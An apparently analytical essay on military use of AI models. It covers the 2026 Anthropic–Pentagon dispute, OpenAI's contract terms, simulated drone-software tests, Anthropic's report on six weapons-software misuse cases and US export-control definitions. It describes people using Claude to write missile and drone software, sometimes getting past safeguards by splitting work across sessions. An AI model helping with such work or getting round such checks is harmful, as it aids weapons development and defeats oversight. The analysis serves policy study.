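By then US forces had captured Nicolás Maduro in a raid on Venezuela. Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* recounts press reports that US forces used Claude in the raid through the contractor Palantir. An Anthropic executive asked Palantir about this, which alarmed the Pentagon, but Anthropic disputed that the question signalled disapproval.

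On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, since they imply that the company is both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation, then made it formal on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the Pentagon's risk assessment, emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

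Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and that Hegseth's designation of the company under a law aimed at sabotage was baseless. The government no longer argued that Anthropic could access a deployed model.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one on 25 September to uphold a separate designation under a 2018 law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. The judges noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. However, the refusals that the government's lawyers kept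 citing in California came from the health agency's commercial model.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November, before the court had decided, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

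For now, the designation under the 2018 law stands and keeps Claude out of the military's information systems. The Pentagon had already prepared to stop using Claude. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, described the last stage of that transition in September.

### Grey areas and who decides them

Anthropic based its refusal on what its models can do. Its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* argued that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and would endanger American troops as well as civilians. It also called mass domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights. Amodei had told the Pentagon that a promise to stay within the law would not be enough, because AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. As far as Anthropic knew, its two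 exceptions had not affected any government mission.

The Pentagon argued that a supplier should have no say over lawful military operations. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors would never hold "veto power" over his department. Michael objected to terms that went beyond the law and to what he called an "approval role" for Anthropic in operational decisions. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had told the military at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. The judge in California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policies.

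An office choosing software a year ahead could easily make such a call, but a crew under missile attack would have no time for it. Defence against incoming missiles is one of the main reasons for letting weapons fire without waiting for a person. This partly supports the complaint in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the America First Policy Institute, that a vendor's control over lawful uses creates "operational uncertainty".

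A senior official also complained to the news site Axios that there was "considerable gray area" around the restrictions and that the Pentagon could not negotiate each use with Anthropic. Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, told Scientific American that a generous reading is that surveillance is impossible to define in the age of AI. A pessimistic reading, he said, is that officials "call it a gray area" because they want to use the models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons but don't want to say so.

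The generous reading is more convincing for surveillance than for weapons, because "select and engage targets without a person" is a fairly narrow description, though the swarm chasing a scattered tank formation is a hard case even under that description. The pessimistic reading may be right, but a demand for "all lawful uses" is weak evidence of what officials planned to do. Officials with no interest in either use might still have refused to ask a supplier's permission. Hegseth's remark about a veto fits that explanation better than it fits either of Asaro's.

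Asaro was more worried about a use that Anthropic's exceptions might not cover. The Israeli military's Lavender and Gospel systems have reportedly used AI to produce long lists of targets. Because a person approves the targets before a strike, the systems fall outside a strict definition of autonomous weapons, but in Asaro's view they still automate the targeting. Claude may already have been used in a similar way. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used it in the bombing of Iran for purposes including "target identification". Anthropic's public policy explicitly prohibits targeting.

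### OpenAI's conditional promise

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Hegseth's deadline and described it on 28 February. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines", including a ban on using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". The contract is less restrictive, because it permits "all lawful purposes" and bars the military from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where a law, a regulation or the Pentagon's own policy already requires human control.

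The word "independently" already narrows the promise, because a model that proposes targets for an officer to approve arguably does not direct anything independently, even if the officer approves every proposal within seconds.

The condition about human control narrows the clause further, because Directive 3000.09 does not require an operator to approve each target. If senior officials approve a weapon that chooses its own targets, as the directive allows, and no other rule requires human control over it, the clause would not stop an OpenAI model from directing that weapon. The next sentence of the contract requires rigorous testing of AI in "autonomous and semi-autonomous systems", which suggests the parties did not mean to exclude AI from such weapons altogether.

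The clause lets OpenAI end the contract if the military uses a model in breach of the Pentagon's own policy, which might otherwise remain an internal matter. But the clause applies only where some other rule already requires human control, whereas Anthropic had wanted to rule out autonomous weapons even when they were lawful.

OpenAI argues that later changes in the law cannot weaken these terms, because the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today. The published wording only partly supports this, because the sentence about testing cites the 2023 directive by date, but the sentence about weapons refers to "Department policy" without a date. This could matter soon, since the White House has ordered an update of the directive. Even if OpenAI is right, the terms would be tied to a version of the directive that allows autonomous weapons.

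OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the principle as "human responsibility for the use of force", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). This too is weaker than human control, because a commander can be responsible for an attack by a weapon that chose the target itself, just as an officer who lays a minefield is responsible for it.

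Much of the contract remains secret. The Intercept obtained an amended version dated 27 February in which the government had completely blacked out a section called "System Oversight". The same version provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, and help staff use the system. OpenAI presents its personnel "in the loop" as a safeguard, but the visible text describes technical support. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that other documents contained a Pentagon request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon replied that these were drafts and that the final contract had no such provision.

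### Does a cloud-only model stay out of weapons?

Besides the wording, OpenAI relies on how it deploys its models. It provides them to the Pentagon only through the cloud, so they run in data centres and users reach them over a network. It does not install them on "edge" devices, which are computers at the place of use, such as the one inside a drone. OpenAI says fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device, so models provided only through the cloud cannot power them.

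This argument is reasonable for the fast parts of a weapon's software. A drone steering towards a moving vehicle corrects its course many times a second and may lose its radio link, so it cannot wait for a response from a distant data centre.

Choosing the target is often much less urgent. A model in a data centre could compare surveillance images over several minutes, pick a vehicle and send its position to a launcher, and simpler software on board could do the rest. If no operator had to act after activation, the arrangement would meet the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon system, which does not depend on where the computer is. The cloud-only rule would not prevent this, so OpenAI would have to rely on its contract, classifiers and staff.

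The argument also covers only runtime use. An engineer could ask a cloud model for detection, tracking and guidance software, test it and load it on a drone. The software would then run without any connection to OpenAI, and the model would not have left the data centre. Anthropic's simulated drone tests already work this way.

The contract's weapons clause probably does not close this gap, because writing a program that will later direct a weapon is not, in the ordinary sense, directing one. OpenAI's public policy does prohibit "weapons development", but the Pentagon has a separate agreement that permits use for all lawful purposes, and the published extract contains no ban on development.

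Cloud delivery lets OpenAI's classifiers inspect the engineer's requests, and OpenAI says it retains full control over these safeguards. On this point its arrangement looks stronger than Anthropic's, which had stricter wording but gave Anthropic no view of the prompts. But a classifier still needs a rule to apply, and if the rule forbids only directing autonomous weapons, the classifier would be correct to let through a request for guidance code.

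In its published defence of the agreement, OpenAI does not address software that a cloud model writes for later use on a device. The company's 2 March update added wording only on domestic surveillance. In September, OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that the signed agreement allowed no use of the company's technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", which repeats the original promise but does not address such software.

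Anthropic's exception may have the same gap. The company objected that models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. That is a strong reason to keep Claude from choosing targets during an attack, but a weaker reason to keep it from writing a program that engineers will test for a year. It is unclear whether "lethal autonomous warfare" covers such a program.

### Google and xAI

Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI signed Pentagon contracts in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million. According to The Intercept, all four agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage", and their contracts list "autonomous systems" among the areas in which they would refine their models. "Autonomous systems" could include an unarmed supply truck or an armed drone.

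In 2026, the Pentagon signed deals with eight suppliers for classified networks, including Google and SpaceX, xAI's parent company. The deals permit "lawful operational use", according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*. The Decoder presumes that the other suppliers accepted the same terms as OpenAI, but the announcement does not establish this. Emirates 24|7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX* reports that one supplier, which it does not name, said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations.

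If "lawful operational use" is the only limit, a government contract changes less for xAI than for Google. Grok's public rules never mentioned missiles or armed drones, so a military engineer who asks for guidance code gains little from the contract except certainty that the request is allowed. Google's public ban on content that facilitates violence gave a reviewer at least some grounds for refusing the same request.

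The Google and xAI papers that The Intercept has obtained contain no oversight section like OpenAI's. Such a section would be most likely to appear in the documents on the two companies' classified work, which The Intercept was still waiting for in September.

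## Can AI models write weapons software, and has anyone used them to?

Anthropic considers current models too unreliable to run fully autonomous weapons, but they might still be able to write the software for one. In September 2026, the company published results from simulated drone tests that measured what models could write, along with a misuse report describing people who had already tried to use models to write weapons software.

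### Twelve launches to hit a car

In its three drone tests, Anthropic had each model write software to fly a simulated quadcopter into a vehicle, release a payload over a target, or reach a destination with unreliable satellite navigation. The model could revise its code after every flight, with 12 flights per attempt in the vehicle task and 15 in the payload task. In the navigation task it had 12 practice flights, and Anthropic then scored the software on five new ones. Conditions varied slightly between flights so that a model could not memorise them, but all the models faced the same set of conditions.

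Anthropic compared four of its own models with Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run the model outside the developer's oversight.

| Simulated task | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a parked, brightly coloured car | 80% | 70% | 53% | 15% | 5% |
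| Hit a car moving at road speed | 47% | 20% | 17% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Hit the vehicle, all nine settings | 20% | 13% | 10% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| Drop within 5 metres of a still target | nearly all | 92% | nearly all | 83% | 92% |
| Drop within 5 metres of a slowly moving target | 76% | 77% | 69% | 53% | missed most |
| Drop within 5 metres of a weaving target in gusts | 28% | 4% | 7% | almost none | almost none |

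For the vehicle task, each model made five attempts in each of nine settings, or 540 launches. The score counts every launch, including the early ones that a model uses to find its mistakes. A model that missed twice and then hit ten times in a row would score 83 percent, so Opus 5's 80 percent against the parked car probably means its finished programs seldom missed.

Its overall rate of 20 percent is low mainly because Anthropic included so many hard settings. Only Opus 5 ever hit a dull-coloured vehicle, and it did so on 8 percent of launches. No model could reliably hit a vehicle that had camouflage paint, took evasive action or stood among decoys.

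Kimi K3's 1.6 percent amounts to about nine hits, nearly all of them on the parked car. The open-weight model was less far behind on the payload task, where it succeeded on 53 percent of flights against a slowly moving target, compared with 76 percent for Opus 5. In the navigation task, every model except Sonnet 5 could find the destination with an accurate satellite signal. When the signal dropped out, Opus 5 still ended about a third of its flights within five metres of the destination, while Kimi K3 typically finished more than 100 metres away. No model succeeded in the hardest navigation setting.

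Anthropic also tested the early steps of the kill chain by having the model examine the evidence itself instead of writing a program to do so. Mythos Preview estimated where 6,000 outdoor photographs were taken, without any location data. Its median error was 37 kilometres, and it placed nearly a quarter of the photographs to within one kilometre. The best players of GeoGuessr, an online game of guessing places from street images, have a median error of 151 kilometres on a similar task. An error of 37 kilometres is far too large for aiming a weapon, and Anthropic says these tests do not closely represent locating someone on a battlefield in near-real time.

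### What the drone tests leave out

Anthropic flew no real drones, and its simulated camera images are far simpler than real ones. This makes recognition easier in some ways, although a vehicle is also easier to hide in a simulated landscape. The models had no internet access, library of complete solutions or human partner. Anthropic therefore treats the results as a lower bound on what the models can do, and warns that the lead over open-weight models "should not be mistaken for safety".

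The idea of a floor is convincing for the software, because a person who could look things up and fly real tests would probably get further with the same model. It is less convincing for the whole weapon, because a program that works in a simulator can fail on a real aircraft due to vibration, dust or a badly fitted sensor, and the builder still needs materials and a workshop.

Anthropic also did not directly measure uplift, the difference a model makes to what people could do without it. That would have required comparing engineers who used a model with engineers who did not. Uplift may be small for a well-equipped army. Ukrainian attack drones can already fly the last few hundred metres on their own after an operator has marked the target. A small group with drones but no programmer has much more to gain.

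There is some evidence that proven software has kept its value even though AI models can write code. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage operation that used AI models throughout its hacking. The operators stole a complete development kit for a drone vision system and spent several days taking the system apart. They had access to a capable coding model and evidently still thought a company's finished product was worth stealing.

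### Six cases on one company's platform

The same report's chapter on conventional weapons covers six cases that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In four of them, people used Claude to develop weapons or targeting software. The fifth user gathered intelligence on foreign weapons, and the sixth was a Russian procurement manager who sourced goods for government and defence customers.

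| Country | Who the users appeared to be | What they wanted from Claude | How far they got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yemen | A weapons cell in the north | Guidance, navigation and control software for a rocket and missiles | Test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success |
| China | Someone linked to a defence manufacturer | A fire-control specification and software for a weapon against torpedoes | A proposal of more than 200 pages and pieces of the software |
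| Russia | A small freelance team | Software for a swarm of autonomous attack drones | Simulated tests, with some code loaded onto real circuit boards |
| China | A military researcher | Software for choosing air-defence targets and planning jamming | Twelve versions of a suite with about 16 modules |
| China | An intelligence editor with a team of three | Reports on microwave weapons and their suppliers | Finished briefings, but no weapons software |

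Anthropic has no evidence that any of these people put a working weapon into service, and it says the developers already had access to the hardware and expertise in it. The cases therefore show that people with weapons projects found a model useful, but not that they would have failed without one. Claude probably helped most in Yemen, where it replaced human software engineers.

### Purposes visible in the conversation

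The torpedo case was easy to identify as weapons work. Fire control is a weapons function by definition, and the user wanted a Chinese defence manufacturer to approve the specification, which would have moved the project on to certification and operational testing. The user claimed to be a manufacturer in the US defence sector, but that would not have helped even if true, because Anthropic's public policy bans work on lawful weapons too and makes no exception for defensive ones that destroy torpedoes. The most innocent-looking part was a comparison with American anti-torpedo programmes based on public information, which a naval journalist could also have requested.

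The Russian drone project had several features that can tie a program to a weapon. The team trained a recognition model on footage of combat in Ukraine and divided what the model recognised into "enemy" and "friendly". The software could select a target, including a person, and order a detonation without a human decision. If the team had installed it on armed drones, those drones would have met the American, Red Cross and draft treaty definitions of an autonomous weapon. The team repeatedly used a fixed strike point in Ukraine's Donetsk region in its demonstrations.

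Yet parts of the same project would have looked ordinary on their own. Code that lets a group of drones share information and keep working when one fails would also suit a fleet that surveys crops. The team did both civilian and military work. Of the nine accounts Anthropic linked to it, eight contained only ordinary freelance jobs, so a reviewer who judged the team by its usual work would have cleared it.

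Claude wrote software for the project during development, while a different, much smaller language model on the drone would choose at runtime whether to attack, observe or return to base.

The Chinese software for suppressing air defences ranks an opponent's radars, missile sites and command posts by value and vulnerability, then assigns jamming flights to them over a campaign of several days. It has little in common with robotics code, because it does not track objects with a camera or steer a vehicle. The word "targeting" in Anthropic's policy covers it, but definitions of autonomous weapons would not, because the software does not attack anything itself.

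A generous reviewer might have taken the software's early versions for a wargame or an academic study, since designers and analysts also model radars and missile batteries. The user later changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker and major air bases. This content raised suspicion, but a commercial wargame could feature the same places. The question was largely settled by information about the user, whom Anthropic linked to Chinese research institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Sciences. Those links made the wargame explanation much less plausible.

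### Purposes that only the wider project revealed

The Yemeni cell's work comes closest to the problem of civilian and weapons software sharing code. Much of what the cell wanted was software to steady and steer a flying vehicle, and it began with an open-source autopilot, a type of program that hobbyists and survey companies also use. The cell ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code.

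No single session revealed the cell's full intent, but together the sessions showed work on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a stated range goal of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic version. Survey drones and rockets both need to stay level, but the ballistic missile work made the military purpose clear. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests, but not all.

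The cell then fired a guided rocket, and within hours its members returned to Claude for help working out why the test had failed. This is the chapter's clearest link between a model and a physical weapon. By then Claude had already written much of the software, and banning the accounts could not undo that work. The cell had also built offline simulation tools that did not depend on Claude.

Anthropic says it found all four development projects through internal investigations into suspected weapons work. Investigators can compare sessions and accounts, but a model answering one request about an autopilot can use only that conversation.

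In the microwave-weapons case, the user openly asked about weapons that disable drone swarms, but the purpose was not clear from the start. The user tried to identify a particular component and its supplier from public information, as a defence journalist might. But this user wanted briefings for restricted circulation among senior Communist Party, military or security officials, and aimed to reverse-engineer a weapon and develop countermeasures.

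Anthropic also points to "state-grade tradecraft", such as formal methods of analysis and the ranking of sources by credibility. This is weak evidence of a state employer, since careful journalists and academics rank their sources too. It is debatable whether the research breaks a ban on developing weapons. Collecting facts about another country's weapon is different from designing one, although the plan to copy it makes the difference smaller.

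### Who were the users, and can anyone check?

Anthropic can read what users typed, but it usually has to infer who they were. On its *Threat Intelligence* page, which describes the team behind the report, Anthropic promises attribution only "where the evidence allows". The evidence varies a good deal among the weapons cases. For the air-defence software, Anthropic relied on account data and content flagged by its safeguards. It associates the torpedo work with a Chinese manufacturer but cannot attribute it to a specific organisation.

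The Russian drone team appeared to have ties to a regional university. Its members said they had funding from the defence ministry and two state-backed technology programmes, but Anthropic could not verify this. The company concluded that they were freelancers, not a state body. Basu (2026) omits that distinction in *Anthropic report*, a summary for the news site Axios, and writes that models are "already helping U.S. adversaries develop kamikaze drones".

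Anthropic did not name the Yemeni users. Naharnet's *Anthropic says Yemen fighters used AI to seek guided weapons* (2026) considers the Houthis, an Iran-backed armed movement, the likely culprits because they control much of northern Yemen. A group that test-fires rockets in Houthi territory probably needs at least the movement's tolerance, but the location does not establish who gave the orders. *Users in Houthi-held Yemen tried to develop advanced weapons with AI* (El Deeb, 2026) quotes Hazam al-Assad, a member of the Houthis' political bureau, who called it "unreasonable and illogical" that they would rely on open sources and said they had modern production capabilities of their own. Even so, a force with its own weapons factories might use Claude to make up for a shortage of programmers.

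Outsiders can do little to test any of this. Security researchers made the same complaint about an earlier Anthropic report, on a cyber-espionage campaign in 2025. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* objected that the report gave defenders not one "indicator of compromise", a technical trace they could look for in their own systems. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports other critics' doubts that AI agents could carry out multi-step tasks without human input. The drone tests have since undercut those doubts, because the models worked through a dozen flights alone.

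The complaint about evidence is still reasonable. Anthropic's 2026 report lists technical indicators for some of its hacking cases, but the weapons chapter gives only summaries and diagrams. The company has a good reason to withhold the conversations, which would contain weapons engineering. Governments, UN panels and outside investigators have traditionally exposed weapons programmes by examining recovered hardware and public sources, which others could re-examine. Anthropic has shared information with public- and private-sector partners, who may be able to check more than the public can.

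Anthropic also has interests that could bias its reports. It used the drone tests to argue that democracies should protect their advantage in computer chips, and half of its weapons cases involve China. But a company has little to gain from announcing that a cell used its product to write missile guidance software, so Anthropic seems unlikely to have invented the cases. Its account of what people asked for is more trustworthy than its account of who employed them.

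### A rifle that took spoken orders

OpenAI faced a simpler case in January 2025. An engineer known online as STS 3D had built a device that aimed and fired a rifle in response to spoken orders. In a video that spread on Reddit, he told it "we're under attack from the front left and front right", and the rifle began firing at nearby walls. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Shuts Down Developer Who Made AI-Powered Gun Turret*, the device used OpenAI's Realtime API to interpret the orders. The API connects outside programs to a model capable of live conversation.

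Tangermann's *OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle* reports that OpenAI said it had "proactively identified" the violation and told the developer to stop. The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks developer who linked ChatGPT to weapons system* adds that the company revoked his access to the service. The video had made the device famous, so it is hard to judge how much work OpenAI had to do to detect the violation.

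Anyone who watched the video could see a weapon, but the model may have had much less evidence of one. An instruction to turn a motorised mount to the left is the same whether the mount carries a rifle or a camera, and talk of an attack could come from a game. Because the device used the model at runtime, OpenAI could stop its model from interpreting the orders by withdrawing access. The engineer kept the mount and the rifle, and could in principle connect them to another model.

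OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) followed a month later with eight case studies. Their titles refer to surveillance, deceptive employment, influence campaigns, scams and hacking, but not to weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) describes the misuse covered in Anthropic's weapons chapter as a new category.

Neither company's disclosures show how common such work is. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel of the cases it had detected. This favours projects whose purpose eventually became clear from a named target, a detonation command or a failed launch. Someone who asked Claude only for a tracker, then mounted it on a weapon months later, would probably not appear in such a report.

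## How have export-control laws defined weapons software?

Governments had to deal with harmless-looking code that could be used in weapons long before AI companies did. A firm that exports a navigation program may be supplying a farm or a missile factory, and officials want to know which before the program leaves. Export-control laws use three methods. Lists of technical features control items based on what they can do. The "specially designed" test controls items based on what their developers made them for. End-use controls apply based on who the buyer is or what the buyer will do with the item, whatever its features.

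The United States uses all three in two sets of regulations. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and other military items on the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover most other goods, software and technology, including the dual-use items on the Commerce Control List.

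Much of the Commerce list comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries agree on common lists of conventional arms and dual-use goods and enforce them under their own laws. The process is slow; the United States adopted decisions from Wassenaar's December 2019 meeting only in March 2021, in the Federal Register's *Export Administration Regulations Implementation of Wassenaar Arrangement 2019 Plenary Decisions* (2021). The Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal group of 35 countries, tries to limit the spread of missiles and drones that could deliver weapons of mass destruction.

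### Lists of technical features

A list works best when officials can measure what makes an item dangerous, such as a drone's range. The thresholds have to change as civilian products improve. The Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), a revision of the munitions list that took effect in September, dropped some anti-jamming antennas because civilian users increasingly need them to protect satellite navigation. For other such antennas, it made the switching-speed threshold fifty times stricter.

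The department also explained that many entries describe form, function and performance because listing model numbers instead would lead to "incomplete controls when an item is renamed or slightly modified". This problem is worse for software, which anyone can rename or rearrange in minutes.

The EAR limit how far controls extend to technology that controlled and uncontrolled products share. An entry that controls the software or technology "required" for a product covers only the portion "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled performance level. In an example from the Bureau of Industry and Security, a product is controlled if it runs at 400 megahertz or more. A manufacturer can reach only 399 megahertz with technologies A, B and C, but exceeds 400 by adding D and E. Only D and E are "required", although the manufacturer uses all five.

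Applied to tracking, this method would leave the Kalman filter uncontrolled and control only what makes a military tracker better than a civilian one. But the tracker in a munition may be no better than the one in a sports camera, in which case no threshold can separate them.

Some export-control entries identify an item by its function. The US munitions list in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, includes fire control computers for aircraft. It also includes flight control systems that automatically change course to reduce the danger from hostile threats, and software that can simulate battle management or the effects of listed weapons. Few civilian robots need any of these functions. The weapons section of Anthropic's usage policy takes a similar approach. Detection and tracking are harder to list this way because they have the same names in civilian robots and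 in weapons.

### What "specially designed" catches and releases

If two programs can't be told apart by performance or function, the regulations can still distinguish them by how each was developed. They do this through the term "specially designed," which is defined in section 772.1 of the EAR and section 120.41 of the ITAR. The EAR definition took effect in October 2013, and exporters need to apply it only when the relevant list entry uses the term, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014).

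The first part of the "specially designed" test is broad. An item meets it if its development gave it properties peculiarly responsible for the performance or function described in the entry. A part, an accessory or a piece of software also meets it if it is "for use in or with" a listed item, which covers a screw in a missile as well as a tracker.

The Bureau of Industry and Security uses a garage door opener to explain "peculiarly responsible." One EAR entry controls equipment specially designed to set off explosive charges electrically. A garage door opener sends a coded signal that activates another device, and someone could use it to set off a charge. But the opener does not meet this part of the test, because its range is shorter and its coding simpler than such equipment usually needs. The same reasoning would help the maker of a parcel drone whose release latch could also drop a grenade.

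The definition then releases some parts and software that its catch provision would otherwise cover. The EAR version has six grounds for release, and the ITAR version, in the eCFR's *Specially designed*, has five.

| Ground for release | EAR | ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| An official ruling has already placed the item under a less restrictive heading | Yes | Yes |
| The item is a screw, spring, wire or similar | Yes | Yes |
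| It matches an item used in an unlisted product that is or was in production | Yes | Yes |
| The developer knew it would serve both listed and unlisted products | Yes | Yes |
| The developer made it for general purposes, with no particular product in mind | Yes | Yes |
| The developer made it only for unlisted products | Yes | No |

For three of these grounds (a match with an existing item, mixed use, and use only in unlisted products), the EAR treat products they control only for anti-terrorism reasons much like unlisted products.

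To claim a release based on knowledge or purpose, a developer needs documents from the time of development, such as design concepts, marketing plans, patent declarations or contracts. Without them, the release is unavailable even if the developer's account is true. A developer also can't avoid knowledge by declining to ask, because knowledge under the ITAR includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness from wilful avoidance of the facts.

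A company with a legal department usually has these documents, but someone who writes a tracker alone may not. The regulations list them only as examples, so a dated design note or project description might also count.

### A sports-camera tracker in a missile

Suppose a company writes a tracking library for sports cameras and sells it for two years before a missile maker buys a copy. Suppose also that the relevant export-control entry covers software specially designed for a missile on the munitions list.

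The ITAR's catch applies to the library once it is for use in the missile, even if the company can show that it had only cameras in mind. One ITAR release covers software whose developer knew of both military and civilian uses, and another covers software whose developer had no particular product in mind. Read literally, neither fits a library written only for sports cameras. The EAR have a release for this case, but the ITAR do not. The company might still persuade officials that the first release applies, because the Department of State has suggested that it could cover parts designed solely for certain experimental aircraft outside the munitions list.

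The company has a better argument that does not depend on intent. Its cameras are in production and are not on the munitions list. An unchanged copy of the library has the same function, performance, form and fit as the software in those cameras, so the ITAR release it from control. The library can therefore be exported on its own without the ITAR approval that the missile needs.

Changing the library may end this release. The EAR defines the form of software as its "design, logic flow, and algorithms", and its fit as its ability to connect with other items. If the missile maker's engineers change only the interface, so that the library can read the missile's sensor, the release may still apply. The regulations treat a physical product as equivalent if its form has changed solely for fit, but they don't specify whether this also applies to software.

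If the engineers retrain the library to recognise armoured vehicles and ignore decoys, its function and performance no longer match the camera version. They also know that the new version is only for the missile, so no other release applies and the new version is specially designed. The camera version remains civilian. This is sensible because the control covers the work done for the weapon but not the shared code.

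Two variations of this case have less comfortable results. In the first, the company's original marketing plan names both camera makers and missile makers. That plan would be evidence for the mixed-use release, so a properly documented early interest in weapons can help an exporter. In the second, the company writes the library for the missile and later sells it for cameras. The release for matching products does not depend on which product came first, so software written for a weapon could lose its controls when an unlisted product adopts it.

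The Department of State closed a similar loophole for aircraft parts. Parts for the most advanced American aircraft might have fallen outside one entry because foreign military aircraft later used them too. The department prevented this in 2023 with a temporary rule that mentioned the KF-21, a South Korean fighter, and made the change permanent in the 2025 revision.

The ITAR also control "defense services", which include helping a foreign person design, develop or test a listed weapon. If the missile maker is foreign, the camera company's engineers would need approval to help fit the library, even if the library needs none. Like Anthropic's and OpenAI's usage policies, this rule restricts what people do, not only which code they hand over.

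### Swarming drones and collision avoidance

Some entries apply regardless of the developer's purpose. Category VIII(h)(12) of the munitions list covers drone flight control and vehicle management systems "with swarming capability". It does not use the term "specially designed", so none of that term's releases applies. The entry therefore treats a company that can prove it wrote its software for surveying orchards the same as an arms manufacturer.

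The entry's current text in the eCFR describes drones that operate without human input and interact with each other to avoid collisions and fly in formations. They can also adapt in real time to changes in the "operational/threat environment" or, if armed, coordinate targeting. The January 2025 revision changed two other paragraphs about aircraft parts in the same category but did not change this one. If the drone can fly 300 kilometres or more, the entry is also marked as missile technology, a category that follows the Missile Technology Control Regime.

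Collision avoidance alone probably does not trigger the control, because the word "and" joins it to formation flying and adaptation. A delivery drone that swerves to avoid another company's drone should therefore fall outside it, as should a light show in which each drone follows a precomputed path and does not react to the others.

A drone fleet that surveys an orchard comes much closer to fitting the entry. The drones may keep apart, hold a formation, and redivide the rows when a drone fails or the wind rises. Wind is a change in the operational environment, and the slash in "operational/threat" suggests that the entry does not require an enemy. The words "if weaponized" confirm that unarmed drones can qualify.

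Another paragraph of the category covers technical data directly related to the listed systems, and the ITAR counts software as technical data. In the Russian drone project that Anthropic described, the code for sharing information and handling failures looked ordinary on its own. If the drones also flew in formation, the swarming entry could cover that code whether the drones were used in combat or in an orchard.

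An exporter and an official can apply the entry to the same product without investigating anyone's motives, but it may also control useful civilian software. If farmers and rescue teams adopt swarms widely, the State Department may have to relax the entry, as it did for the antennas. In 2025 the department asked the public which items covered by its revisions might come into civilian use within five years, and whether more precise criteria could replace "specially designed".

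### Software that learns to read satellite images

A list can also be too narrow. In January 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* added an entry to the Commerce list under the classification number (ECCN) 0D521. The entry covers software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a common type of image-recognition model, to analyse geospatial imagery and point clouds. A point cloud is a set of measured points in space, such as the output of a laser scanner.

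The software must also meet four criteria. It must give the user a graphical interface for picking out objects, such as vehicles or houses, as positive and negative examples. It must adjust the positive examples so that they vary less in scale, colour and rotation. It must train the network on the examples, then find objects in new images by matching their rotational pattern.

A program that did the same work through typed commands would fall outside the entry because it had no graphical interface. So would software that trained a different kind of network, such as a transformer, even if it found vehicles more accurately. The law firm WSGR advised that software lacking any one of the four features was probably outside the entry, but that separate pieces of software were probably covered if they had all four when combined.

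The entry was narrow but still affected civilian robotics. Braverman and Wong (2020) warned in *U.S. Adopts Strict Controls for Export of Certain Geo-Spatial Imagery Software Technology* that the entry included some software for autonomous vehicles. Exporters needed a licence for every country except Canada, and the only licence exception was for US government agencies.

The bureau gave only the standard grounds for this type of entry: that an item may provide a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy reasons justify control. It did not explain why matching rotational patterns was more dangerous than other ways of finding a vehicle in a photograph.

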